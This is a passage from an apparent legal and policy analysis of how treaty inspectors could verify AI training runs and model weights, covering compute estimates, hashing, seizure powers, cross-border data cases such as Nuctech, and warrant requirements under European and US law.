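Inspectors could make two estimates of a training run's computing use and compare them. One could use a common rule of thumb for language models, in which the number of arithmetic operations is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, just above the range in which Scher and colleagues would let inspectors approve a run.

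The second estimate comes from the hardware. An H100 chip performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days. If the logs showed that the job ran for three weeks, the operator would need to explain the difference.

The Commission can get the first set of figures under Articles 91 and 92, at least for models on the European market. The second set needs job logs and electricity records, which a British-style audit notice could require if its purpose allowed. But a three-day run is far shorter than the 28 days' notice for an Ofcom audit, so a company could receive the notice, finish a forbidden run and clear the machines more than three weeks before the audit. Audits of training runs would therefore depend on logs that the operator cannot alter, or on instruments already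 in place.

### Identifying a model

A treaty inspectorate may also need to confirm that the model on a company's servers is the one it declared or the one that evaluators tested. An inspector with access to the weights can do this fairly easily by running the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of characters. Identical files always produce the same string, and changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different string. The inspector can leave with the string and compare it later without taking any of the company's secrets.

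The inspector has to run the calculation on equipment that the company does not control, or the company could display the expected answer. The EU's implementing regulation might allow this, because it covers access to weights and the hosting infrastructure. Ofcom's remote viewing would not allow it, because the provider's employees operate everything.

A matching string proves that the declared model is present, but the company may have others. Companies routinely adjust their models after release, so a different string does not prove cheating. Inspectors would have to ask for a record of each change and then test whether the altered model still behaved like the original. Article 92 provides for this kind of evaluation.

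## Copying, seizing and reaching data held elsewhere

Inspectors can't reduce most evidence to a hash, so the law must also specify what they may do with the files and machines they find.

Officials could view, copy, seal or seize material. Viewing means looking at a screen, document or machine in place and leaving with only notes. Copying gives the official a duplicate while the owner keeps the original. Sealing means closing a room, container or machine so that nobody can reach the contents without leaving a trace. Seizing means taking the item away from its owner.

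A power to copy material, seize it or reach data held elsewhere does not imply either of the other two. Ofcom's inspectors can copy documents without a warrant but cannot seize them. A Schedule 15 warrant includes seizure, and Article 75a of the EU AI Act provides for sealing.

| | Viewing | Copying | Sealing | Seizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Useless to the eye; inspectors have to run a test or a hash | Gives the holder a working model | Preserves a reference copy on site | Carries the same theft risk as copying |
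| Training logs | May be enough to check a single run | Preserves evidence but may reveal training methods | Prevents later editing | Rarely necessary if inspectors have a copy |
| Source code | Practical for short programs | Allows a thorough search but exposes trade secrets | Preserves one version for a later dispute | Rarely necessary |
| Chips | Confirms numbers and serial numbers | Impossible | Stops people using or moving them | Stops their use but erases their working memory |

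Seizing chips would be a poor way to find out what they were used for. A chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, and the weights and logs are usually stored on separate machines. Inspectors who suspected a forbidden training run would do better to secure the logs first and leave the chips switched on until the inspection was finished.

### Why a copied model is a bigger risk than a copied customer file

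A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 200-gigabyte file. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits a second could carry it out of the building in under three minutes. One server with eight H100 chips has enough memory to run it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires declaration only above 16 such chips, so a thief could run the stolen model on that server without breaking the rule.

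A leaked customer file can seriously harm the people in it, but whoever takes it only learns about those people. Someone who copies an AI model's weights has the product itself, without paying for training that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They can often remove the model's safeguards with a little further training, and the company has no reliable way to get every copy back.

A regulator that copied model weights from several laboratories would hold a collection that foreign intelligence services would try very hard to steal. In a treaty inspection, the inspector might be a national of the rival state. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information. They suggest using "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure, where software could analyse a company's files confidentially.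 They say these clusters still need to be built.

For now, a statute could let inspectors test and hash the weights on site but forbid them to remove a copy. If they needed a reference copy for a later dispute, the company could keep an encrypted one in a container sealed by both sides. Logs and source code need a less strict rule. A copied log may reveal a trade secret to a competitor, such as how the company tunes its training, but unlike copied weights, it can't be used to run the model.

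### A server shared by several companies

Data centres hold many companies' files in one building, sometimes on the same machine. An inspector authorised to examine one company's files could end up with other companies' files too.

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with an early version of this problem in *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013). According to the court's own summary, five companies shared a server, and in March 2004 the Norwegian tax authorities asked one of them, Bernh Larsen Holding, to let auditors copy everything on it. The company offered access but refused a full copy, because the server belonged to another company, Kver, and held other firms' data. The authorities then told Kver that they would audit it too. The two companies handed over a backup tape but complained at once, and the tape stayed sealed while the authorities considered the complaint.

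The companies lost in Norway and then, by five votes to two, in Strasbourg. The court accepted that the demand interfered with their right to respect for their home and correspondence, which can cover business premises and company files. It found the interference justified, partly because the companies had chosen to mix their archives and officials could not easily separate them. It also relied on the safeguards: the companies had notice of the audit and a right to complain, their representatives could be present when officials opened the tape, and the authorities had to destroy the copy afterwards.

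In their dissent, available on the legal database Lexploria, two judges agreed that companies should organise their data so that officials can separate it. But they did not think Norway's tax statute allowed officials to copy the whole server and read it in their own offices. Norway's Supreme Court had conceded that the answer did not follow directly from the statute's text. An AI statute could prevent this argument by stating whether officials may copy a complete system and where they may examine it.

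Tenants in a modern data centre would have a stronger case than Bernh Larsen did. They usually keep their data apart, in separate cages or behind separate encryption keys, so officials could not easily blame them for the problem. An inspector who wanted one AI developer's logs would have little excuse for copying a whole storage system that also served a bank and a hospital.

Nine years passed between the demand for the server and the Strasbourg judgment. A sealed copy preserves the evidence during such a dispute, but a treaty inspectorate can't use it to find out in time whether a training run is under way.

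Norwegian tax officials have since gained wider access to personal devices. Raa and Matre, in *The Norwegian Supreme Court clarifies when the tax administration may access*, describe a ruling of 15 April 2026 that let officials, in certain circumstances, copy and review a personal mobile phone during an audit if it was likely to contain business information. The committee of judges split two to one. The question of access to personal phones would also arise at an AI laboratory whose engineers discussed a training run in a private chat group.

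### Equipment that a business depends on

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 restricts seizure. Under section 28(8), the Data Protection Board and its officers may not block access to premises or take equipment into custody if this may harm somebody's day-to-day functioning. The wording could also mean that the harm condition applies only to other "items", in which case officers could never take equipment. The Board may still inspect data and documents. The government's November 2025 timetable delayed most of the Act's working provisions until 2027, so courts have had little chance to interpret the rule.

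This makes sense for data protection, because a firm that loses its servers may be unable to serve the customers whom the law protects. It would not hinder a chip count either, because inspectors can count chips without removing anything.

The Indian rule against disrupting a business would cause more trouble if inspectors found a forbidden training run. They might want to seal the server hall immediately, and the operator could object that this would stop the business. Even removing one server for testing might break the rule, because thousands of chips work in step during a large run and losing a few can halt them all until engineers restart the job from a saved checkpoint. A legislature that copied the rule would need an exception for undeclared chips, and probably a power to seal a hall for a short fixed period.

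### Nuctech and the mailboxes in China

Inspectors may also find that the files they need are in another country. The European Commission faced this problem in April 2024, when it made unannounced inspections of the Polish and Dutch subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. It acted under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets it investigate whether money from non-EU governments distorts the European market. Officials took laptops and phones, according to Stoian (2026), who relays a New York Times investigation in *Raiduri UE, suspiciuni de spionaj și un ordin secret de la Beijing*.

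The officials also wanted to read employees' mailboxes. Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* recounts that Nuctech refused because the mailboxes were on its parent company's servers in China and, it said, Chinese law prevented it from providing them. The Commission can fine a company that hinders an inspection up to 1% of its annual turnover, and can add a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the company continues to refuse.

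Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime. In August 2024, the court refused the suspension. Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Order Highlights the European Commission’s Extensive “Dawn Raid” Powers* (2024) explains that the Commission may inspect the European premises of a company incorporated elsewhere, and that the company must give inspectors access to its information even if the servers are outside the EU. A company can in principle object that compliance would expose it to criminal penalties abroad, but Nuctech's objection did not persuade the judge.

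This was only an interim order, in which a judge takes a provisional view of the arguments. *EU Court Upholds Commission's Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (Batchelor, Junck and colleagues, 2024) overstates the order by saying that the court "held" such demands to be lawful. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Nuctech's appeal in March 2025 (Reuters, *Chinese security firm Nuctech loses appeal against EU inspection*), but that appeal also concerned only Nuctech's request for a suspension.

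The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. Nuctech told the judges it had already handed over data "under duress", at the risk of breaking China's data security law (Crofts, *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information in FSR raid*, 2026). The judges asked whether a company could undermine the Regulation by how it organised its IT. They also explored whether Nuctech could challenge the follow-up decisions on 21 mailboxes (Crofts, *Nuctech’s IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands*, 2026). The main case was still undecided when Simmons & Simmons published *FSR and Nuctech* in mid-2026.

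On 15 May 2026, before the court had ruled, China's Ministry of Justice declared the investigation an improper use of jurisdiction outside the EU's territory. It forbade any organisation or individual to carry out the EU's measures or help with them, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*. A ministry spokesperson accused the EU of seeking "excessive and unnecessary domestic information", in the words of Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026).

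A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* suggested after the 2024 order that companies in this position might need to ask the Chinese authorities for an exemption. After the May announcement, Nuctech has little prospect of getting one. If the Commission asks for more data held in China, the company will probably have to break either EU or Chinese law.

Access is simpler when somebody on the premises can log in to the foreign server. Norwegian police searching the offices of the music service Tidal downloaded source code from an Amazon server in the United States, with help from Tidal's technical director. Norway's Supreme Court allowed this in 2019. That was a criminal search, but logging in through local staff would make access simpler for regulators too. However, a company that expected inspectors could remove its local staff's access beforehand.

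AI developers can easily keep logs in one country and chips in another. A treaty could require operators to store the logs at the same site as the chips. Each state would also need to promise not to use blocking orders like China's against the inspectorate. An ordinary power of entry cannot supply that promise, because it has to come from the foreign government.

### Character.AI and the missing premises

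Some companies have no premises in the regulator's territory, but the GDPR still binds them if they offer services to people in the EU. Character Technologies, an American company, runs Character.AI, where people chat with AI-generated characters. Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, fined it €158,000 on 3 July 2026, although the company had no premises in Italy for the regulator to enter.

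The Garante could investigate partly because the service was public. Cronaca Flegrea's *Intelligenza artificiale e minori, il Garante rafforza le tutele* reports that during a technical check in April 2025, somebody claiming to be a 15-year-old in Italy registered, although the company had said it blocked Europeans under 16. The profile was also visible to everyone by default, according to Diritto.it's *Character.AI, multa del Garante per i dati dei minori*.

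A foreign firm in this position must appoint a representative in the EU. Character Technologies did so only on 31 May 2025, more than a year after its service became available in Italy. The representative is a contact for regulators and must keep a record of how the firm uses personal data. An official could ask for that record at the representative's office, but would not expect to find the firm's servers there.

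The limits of this are clearest in the Garante's order on pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of building a language model. According to Diritto.it, the company must check whether it used the data lawfully and delete whatever it has no valid purpose for keeping. The company has 120 days to comply and report back. The Garante can test the age barrier again by trying to register, but it has no direct way to check whether a training dataset on an American server still exists.

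The Italian data protection authority could block the service, as it did with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. According to Romano, the reasons included that DeepSeek stored data in China and had not designated an EU representative in writing. A block cuts a company off from its Italian users but does not stop it from training its next model.

Opening a European office can change which regulator is in charge. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over its handling of personal data in ChatGPT, and the Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), OpenAI said that it had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023 and that the Irish regulator had formally recognised it in February 2024. According to Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, the court relied on guidance about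 companies that create a main EU establishment during proceedings, and concluded that Italy had lost its competence. An AI law that followed this approach would let a company change its inspector during an investigation. The new inspector could enter the company's local office, but the chips could still be outside Europe, for example in Texas.

### Hiding secrets from inspectors under managed access

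A company under inspection will want to keep unrelated secrets from the inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access list ways to do this during a challenge inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, and log off computer systems. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random, and in exceptional cases admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area.

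Some of these measures resemble what regulators already do to protect legal advice and other confidential papers.

| Managed access measure | Nearest existing practice | Possible use at a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers | Ofcom may not demand legally privileged material | Legal files and unrelated research |
| Covering equipment | No close counterpart | Other tenants' racks and secret cabling designs |
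| Logging off computers | No close counterpart | Payroll and other office systems |
| Restricting analysis to listed chemicals | Keyword searches of copied files | A program that reports only whether a run exceeded the limit |
| Choosing buildings at random | Auditors' sampling | A random choice of racks or log entries |
| Admitting individual inspectors | An independent lawyer's review of disputed papers | One vetted expert reads the source code |

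Logging off computers is the hardest measure to transfer to AI inspection. Inspectors at a chemical works can learn a great deal from tanks and pipes while the computers are logged off. At a data centre they come to inspect the computers themselves, so the host should be able to log off only systems it can show are separate from the AI cluster.

Sampling is a better model for AI inspection. Chemical inspectors ask a plant's staff to take a sample in front of them, and can set their instruments to detect only relevant chemicals, so the analysis need not reveal a commercial recipe. An AI inspector could pick a random stretch of a declared training run and have the operator repeat it from a saved checkpoint. If the resulting weights matched the recorded ones closely enough, the records for that stretch would probably be genuine. Baker and colleagues caution that researchers still need tests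 to detect code and data designed to fool such checks.

Existing law protects trade secrets differently from legal advice. Under British regulators' statutes, a firm generally cannot withhold a document merely because it contains a trade secret. The official may read it, but the law restricts what the official may pass on. Under the Data Protection Act, for example, the regulator's staff commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly disclose confidential information without lawful authority. That may be adequate for a price list, but a prosecution would do little for a laboratory whose weights had already reached a rival. Managed access would protect the laboratory better, because the inspector never receives the secret.

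The Convention also requires a host that hides an object to make every reasonable effort to show that the object has nothing to do with the suspected breach, for instance by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway. Under legal privilege, a company has to show that a paper is legal advice, but not that its contents are innocent. If a legislature applied the privilege rule to trade secrets in an AI laboratory, the company could cover half its racks as trade secrets without further explanation. The statute would also need the Convention's duty and practical ways to meet it, such as uncovering one rack of the inspectors' choice or measuring the power supply to show that the covered machines were idle.

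## When a judge must approve entry

Managed access protects a company's secrets while inspectors are on the premises. Courts can also protect the company before or after the visit. Under prior approval, a judge decides whether officials may enter. Later review takes place after the entry, when a court rules on whether the officials acted lawfully and can order a remedy, such as the return or destruction of copied files.

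A judge's prior approval can prevent harm that a later order couldn't repair. A court can make an inspector return a copied training log, but the inspector will still remember what was in it. Officials who apply to a judge must also state what they are looking for before they enter, so they can't easily invent a reason afterwards.

Later review takes up less of the courts' time, because it happens only if somebody complains. The court also has better information, because it can see which rooms the inspectors entered and what they copied, whereas a judge who approves a visit in advance has to guess how they will behave. The need for surprise is a weaker argument against prior approval, because a judge can hear the application without telling the occupier (an *ex parte* application).

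### How European human rights law came to cover offices

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects a person's private and family life, home and correspondence. It binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom. A public authority may interfere with these rights only as the law allows, and only if the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as public safety or the prevention of crime. The article does not mention companies or warrants, so the European Court of Human Rights has had to decide how it applies to business inspections.

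The court first extended the word "home" to business premises in 1992, in *Niemietz v. Germany*. Investigators had searched the office of Niemietz, a Freiburg lawyer, while trying to identify who had faxed a judge a letter about a criminal case. The court rejected the German government's argument that Article 8 did not cover professional premises, partly because people's working and private lives overlap too much to separate. The investigators had a warrant, but the search still violated Article 8 because the warrant set no real limit on which documents they could look for and the search intruded on the lawyer's duty of secrecy to his clients.

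Companies gained the same kind of protection ten years later, in the European Court of Human Rights' *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002). French officials investigating price-fixing had entered the premises of three road-building firms under a 1945 ordinance that did not require a judge's permission. According to the judgment, they seized documents about contracts that were not on the investigation's list. Wolters Kluwer's *Strasbourg's Long Shadow* explains that the court found a violation because the officials' powers were very wide, no judge had ordered the search and no police officer had supervised it.

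States have more latitude when a search concerns a company rather than an individual, according to a summary of the case law on Issuu. This helped Norway in the Bernh Larsen case over the shared server. An AI developer with only offices and data centres to protect would therefore start from a weaker position than an engineer facing a search of their home.

### When later review can replace a warrant

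In 2003 the Czech competition authority inspected the bakery company Delta Pekárny. The authority's president had approved the inspection, but no judge had (Wolters Kluwer, *No More Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic*). The company took the case to the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2014. The court said that only effective review by a judge afterwards could make up for the missing warrant (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2014).

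Czech law let the company challenge the raid only after the authority had closed the case without finding a breach, or after a final decision that the company had broken the law. The court did not consider this review immediate enough, according to Mondaq's *The Delta Pekárny Case As A Leading Example Of Ineffective Protection*. A summary on Issuu adds that no court had effectively examined whether the inspection was necessary, and that Czech law had no rules on destroying the copies.

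The Czech authority stopped its raids after the judgment. In March 2015 it announced that it would resume them, although Parliament had not changed the law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended* (2015). In February 2016 the Czech Constitutional Court ruled that the 2003 raid had been illegal. If a state relied on weak review after entry for AI inspections, its inspections could be interrupted in the same way, and it would be breaking its treaty obligations until they resumed.

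The European Court of Human Rights viewed Romania's procedure more favourably in *BRD* (2025). In October 2008, inspectors from the Romanian competition authority arrived unannounced and without a warrant at the headquarters of BRD, a bank, and printed 32 emails. The internal report behind the investigation named no particular bank. BRD could challenge the inspection order while the investigation continued, and did so within months. Two Romanian courts considered its arguments, and the second ruled that the inspection was proportionate. The European Court accepted this as adequate review, even though the final Romanian judgment came more than four years after the inspection.

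According to the BRD inspection report, the inspectors arrived at 10.15 a.m. but waited for the bank's head of legal affairs and did not start until 1 p.m. Emails in a bank's archive would probably survive such a delay, but the traces of a training run might not, unless somebody had already prevented the operator from logging in.

Romania lost another part of the same case. Prosecutors investigating some of the bank's employees had seized two of its computers, and the bank had no effective way to get a judge to review the seizure. The court found this disproportionate. Good review of a visit therefore doesn't necessarily cover the equipment that officials take away.

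### Tax inspections without suspicion

The European case closest to a routine AI inspection concerns tax. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), 13 Italian businesses complained about inspections that did not always depend on suspicion. The tax authority chose one company partly because it had not had a general assessment for five years, and visited another on 18 dates. The local head of the tax authority or the revenue police had authorised each inspection and, under Italian case law, did not have to give reasons.

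Italy lost because its officials had almost unlimited discretion and the businesses had no effective remedy afterwards. A business could normally challenge the authorisation in the tax courts only if the inspection led to a tax demand, which might arrive years later. If officials found nothing, the business could not use that route. An AI law with the same defect would leave most operators without a remedy, because treaty inspectors should find nothing wrong on most visits.

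The court did not require Italy to introduce warrants. It accepted that efficiency might justify the lack of prior approval in tax matters if there were other adequate safeguards. It was also prepared to let the authorities select businesses by size, risk or the absence of recent audits, so long as those criteria were binding. But it noted that without public information about which premises officials inspected over time, nobody could check whether they followed the criteria.

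Conventus Law reads the judgment more strictly, as requiring prior authorisation with reasons. That reading fits the court's criticism of the unexplained Italian authorisations, but an authorisation with reasons need not come from a judge. Conventus Law also reports that in December 2025 the court found another violation in Italian tax inspections, in a case brought by the company Agrisud.

Later review must also cover what the inspectors copied. In a 2015 case that Wolters Kluwer describes, French officials had taken the entire contents of some employees' email accounts at the construction firm Vinci. The French court had checked the formalities without examining whether particular documents were irrelevant or legally privileged. The Strasbourg court found a violation because a reviewing judge must examine the disputed documents and be able to order their return. A judge reviewing the copying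 of an AI laboratory's logs would need technical help, since few judges could tell a log of the disputed training run from a log of an unrelated experiment.

Some states provide for both a judge's approval before a raid and court review afterwards. Latvia had both in *Naumenko and SIA Rix Shipping v. Latvia* (2022), and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, although officials had seized large amounts of documents and electronic files. EU law limits what a national judge may review when the inspectors come from the European Commission.

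### The American warrant based on a neutral plan

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution has a stronger presumption in favour of prior approval. It allows no warrant without "probable cause", which in a criminal case means good reason to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out routine inspections whenever an owner objected, because inspectors who visit every building on a street have no evidence against any particular owner.

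In 1967, the US Supreme Court decided two cases on the same day about people who had turned away inspectors without warrants. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a San Francisco tenant had refused to let in housing inspectors. In *See v. City of Seattle*, the owner of a locked warehouse had refused a fire inspector. The court held that both men were entitled to insist on a warrant, but that inspectors could get one without suspecting the particular occupier. Probable cause could consist of reasonable standards for choosing buildings, such as their age or the time since the last inspection. A warrant granted on this basis is called an administrative warrant.

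Justice Clark predicted in dissent that officials would print these warrants in pads of a thousand. His objection still has some force, because a judge with no suspicion to assess may have little to do except sign. The majority nevertheless thought the warrant useful, because without one an occupier can't tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may search or whether the inspector has proper authority.

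*Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied the idea to workplace safety. A federal inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho and told the owner, Barlow, that the business had come up in the agency's selection process and that the agency had received no complaint about him. Barlow refused entry and won because the inspector had no warrant. But the court said the agency could have obtained one by showing that it had chosen the business under a general enforcement plan based on neutral factors, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency wanted to inspect it.

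The neutral plan protects a business from an official with a grudge. In an AI treaty it would also protect a laboratory from a rival government that wanted to inspect it just before an important release. The judge would need to be able to verify the draw, though. An inspectorate could publish its list of sites and its selection program in advance, then run the program on the list using a number that neither side could predict or control. The judge, or an expert the judge appointed, could rerun the program and confirm that it picked the site.

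A neutral plan might also reach undeclared sites, such as the aluminium smelters that Scher and colleagues would visit. A statute could authorise visits at set intervals to all industrial sites above a certain electricity use, and a judge could then approve a visit to a smelter even if nobody suspected its owner. Housing inspections similarly cover ordinary buildings, not just those of licensed businesses. But a court might be less willing to accept a plan that sent inspectors through thousands of factories to find a handful of hidden clusters.

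### Closely regulated industries

American law allows some inspections without a warrant. The Supreme Court has reasoned that people who enter certain heavily supervised trades cannot reasonably expect privacy from inspectors. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a vehicle junkyard in Brooklyn and found stolen parts. The court upheld the search and set out three requirements for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the statute must make inspections certain and regular enough to substitute for a warrant.

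The U.S. Supreme Court took a narrower view of the exception in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep guest records and show them to the police on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The court struck down the requirement to hand over the records by five votes to four, because hotels had no opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers an objection before any penalty applies.

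The majority thought this would burden the police very little, because most owners would cooperate and a review would be needed only if an owner objected. France's data protection inspections work in much the same way. The ruling raises doubts about fines for refusing an inspection on the spot, like the FCC's fine in Corpus Christi, unless a court treats radio as a closely regulated industry.

In *Patel* the court counted only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated over 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle junkyards. It found that hotels, unlike those industries, did not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and that general rules about licences, taxes and clean sheets did not make the hotel trade closely regulated. Justice Scalia, dissenting, considered spot checks of a guest register plainly reasonable because criminals used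 motels for human trafficking and other crimes. Little concludes in *Opinion analysis* that the decision appears to restrict the older doctrine.

### Whether AI development could count as one

No American court appears to have decided whether AI development is a closely regulated industry, the kind that can sometimes be inspected without a warrant. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, a government would have a fairly good argument that the most capable models pose risks at least as serious as those of vehicle junkyards, which the Supreme Court has put in that category. It would have more difficulty showing that the industry as a whole is dangerous. Most data centres store photographs, run payrolls or stream films, and if all of them lost their right to insist on a warrant, the exception would cover a large part of the economy. Any category for AI would have to be much smaller,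 perhaps only developers with clusters above a set size.

The industry's short history is a further obstacle, though it may not be decisive. The Supreme Court has often mentioned a long tradition of government oversight, but in *Donovan v. Dewey*, its 1981 mining case, it said that age could not be the only test, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never be inspected without a warrant. The United States has no detailed federal system of licences, technical standards and regular inspections for AI, and a court would look for one before deciding that developers had accepted frequent visits as part of the business.

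If Congress created such a system, it would easily meet *Burger*'s first requirement, a substantial government interest. The second would be harder to meet, because the government would have to explain why it could not get a warrant beforehand. Los Angeles argued in *Patel* that hotels would falsify their records if they had time to object. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the police could obtain an *ex parte* warrant, or guard the register until a hearing.

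One officer can guard a hotel register, but to protect the evidence in a data centre, officials would have to stop administrators anywhere in the world from deleting logs while leaving the machines running. The argument for avoiding delay is therefore stronger than it was for Los Angeles. But inspectors who got a warrant before arriving would also avoid the delay, so the argument supports applying early more than it supports entering without a warrant.

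Routine inspections would meet the third requirement, because Congress could fix the number of visits and the size of cluster that triggers them. In the mining case, the court approved a system with at least four inspections a year. Challenge inspections would probably fail it, because nobody can know in advance when another state will make an accusation. Resident inspectors would make inspection regular enough, but no court has had to decide whether permanent supervision of a private research laboratory is reasonable under this doctrine.

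Legislators would take a considerable risk if they relied on this exception for a treaty's inspections. After the treaty took effect, a court could rule that AI is not a closely regulated industry, and the United States would then be unable to give the access it had promised. An administrative warrant is much safer and would take little time to get if judges were on call.

### Room for constitutional limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention

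The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to take account of the US Constitution, which a treaty can't override. *Challenging Challenge Inspections* (Hersey and Ventura, 1998) is among the papers by American lawyers that examine the Convention's challenge inspections under the Fourth Amendment.

Part X of the Verification Annex, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state facing a challenge inspection to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional obligations on property rights, searches and seizures. If the state gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the concern that prompted the inspection by other means. It may not use the clause to hide a breach of the Convention.

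If an American court refused a warrant for one building, the government would therefore still have to offer something else, such as records or a view of the building from outside. For an AI site, it might offer electricity readings or a remote test of the declared model. These would not always resolve the suspicion, and the inspectors would have to decide whether the state had done its best or was using the court's refusal as an excuse.

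The timetable also leaves time for a court hearing. The inspected state has up to 108 hours after the team reaches the point of entry to give access within the requested perimeter, or five days including the minimum 12 hours' notice. The limits are tighter for many declared plants, where the state must bring the team to the perimeter within 24 hours and the briefing before access may last no more than three hours. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 24 hours in total and has no constitutional clause. A country that requires warrants could comply only if its officials could reach a judge at night and had most of the paperwork ready.

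### What an American judge must be shown

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now part of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, requires the government to ask a plant's owner or operator for consent before inspectors enter. The owner or operator may refuse "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government must obtain a warrant. The court normally hears the application *ex parte*, meaning without the owner or operator taking part. A magistrate judge can issue the warrant, because the U.S. Code's definition of "judge of the United States" includes magistrate judges.

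The Act requires different evidence for the two kinds of inspection.

| | Routine inspection | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of warrant | Administrative | Criminal |
| Suspicion of a breach | None | Probable cause |
| Sites | Those that must report data and are open to routine inspection | Any facility or location that the treaty allows inspectors to visit |
| Reasons for choosing the site | Proof that the selection followed the Convention's procedures | Information from the OPCW and the evidence or reasons given by the accusing state |
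| Scope | Purpose, areas, items and documents, with start and end times | Areas, records, data, equipment, computers and samples, with start and end times |
| Limits on frequency | For most sites, one routine inspection a year | None stated |

For a Schedule 3 plant, the government's sworn statement must show that the Convention is in force for the United States and that the OPCW's Technical Secretariat chose the site by the Convention's weighted random draw. The draw serves as the neutral plan from *Barlow's*. If everything is in order, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant, so the judge could not refuse just because they disliked the treaty.

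The government must also show that a routine visit would not exceed the annual limits. Apart from the one-visit limit in the table, the United States accepts no more than 20 routine inspections a year across Schedule 3 plants and those making other organic chemicals. An AI version would have to drop these limits, because declared sites would be monitored continuously under the draft treaty. A better model for continuous monitoring is the facility agreement, which can replace the normal procedures under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for inspections*. An operator could agree to resident inspectors and permanent instruments, perhaps as a condition of a licence, and the government would use warrants only for disputes.

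A judge's approval is harder to get for a challenge inspection. The government has to present evidence showing probable cause to believe that somebody has violated or is violating the Act. An accusation from a foreign government may not be enough by itself. The *ex parte* hearing helps the government because the company's lawyers are absent. But the Act requires the notice to the owner to include all appropriate evidence or reasons that the accusing state has provided, so secret intelligence would still be hard to use.

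Several of the Act's other provisions would work badly for AI. The government may apply for a warrant only after it has notified the owner, so an owner who refuses consent gains time while officials go to court. For AI, the government should be able to get the warrant first and ask for consent on arrival. The Act also generally excludes research and personnel data from inspections unless the Convention requires access. An AI inspector would need both, because the record of a training run is research data and staff lists show whom to interview.

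The Act's detailed rules for administrative warrants do not clearly apply to the initial inspection of a site, because its definition of a routine inspection excludes initial inspections. The general power to seek a search warrant probably does apply. An AI treaty would depend on initial inspections to establish how many chips each site held, so an implementing statute should expressly mention these inspections.

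The president may refuse any inspection that could threaten national security. The Convention allows a state to protect national security through managed access, which is much narrower than a right to keep inspectors out. If the United States and China both wrote a similar power of refusal into their AI laws, each could close its most important laboratories to the other without involving a court.

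### Conditions for combining court approval with random visits

The American Act shows that a legislature can require a judge's approval without requiring suspicion. For this to work in an AI treaty, the statute has to define which sites are in the draw and how often inspectors may visit them, and the selection rules must bind the inspectorate. The judge can then check, without knowing anything about machine learning, whether the site was selected in the draw and whether the proposed visit stays within the limits on areas, records and time.

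Officials should apply for a warrant before they arrive and without warning the operator, and a judge should be available at any hour. Many American states already make this possible by letting judges consider warrant applications by telephone. The warrant should let officials suspend remote access to the logs as soon as they reach the site, even if they have to wait for a lawyer before reading anything.

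European states could inspect business premises without a warrant if they provided strong review afterwards. Operators would need to be able to go to court promptly, even after a visit that found nothing, and the court would need the power to order copied data returned or destroyed. States should also publish which sites they have inspected, at least after some delay, so that outsiders can check that the sites were chosen honestly. These conditions are demanding, so a warrant based on a neutral plan may be simpler even where human rights law does not require one.

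Court approval fits challenge inspections less well. A judge who has to find probable cause must be free to refuse, and some accusations will rest on evidence that is too weak to persuade a judge or too secret to show one. A treaty could reduce refusals by requiring the accusing state to supply evidence that a court can use. It would still need a clause like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, obliging the host to offer other ways of answering the accusation when its courts refuse entry.

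## Court control split between two levels in the European Union

When an American factory owner refuses a chemical weapons inspection, a single judge decides whether the inspectors may enter. European Union law divides this role between national and EU courts when the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides to inspect a company. If the company resists, a judge in the country concerned checks whether the use of force would be reasonable. Only the EU's own courts in Luxembourg may rule on whether the Commission's decision to inspect was lawful.

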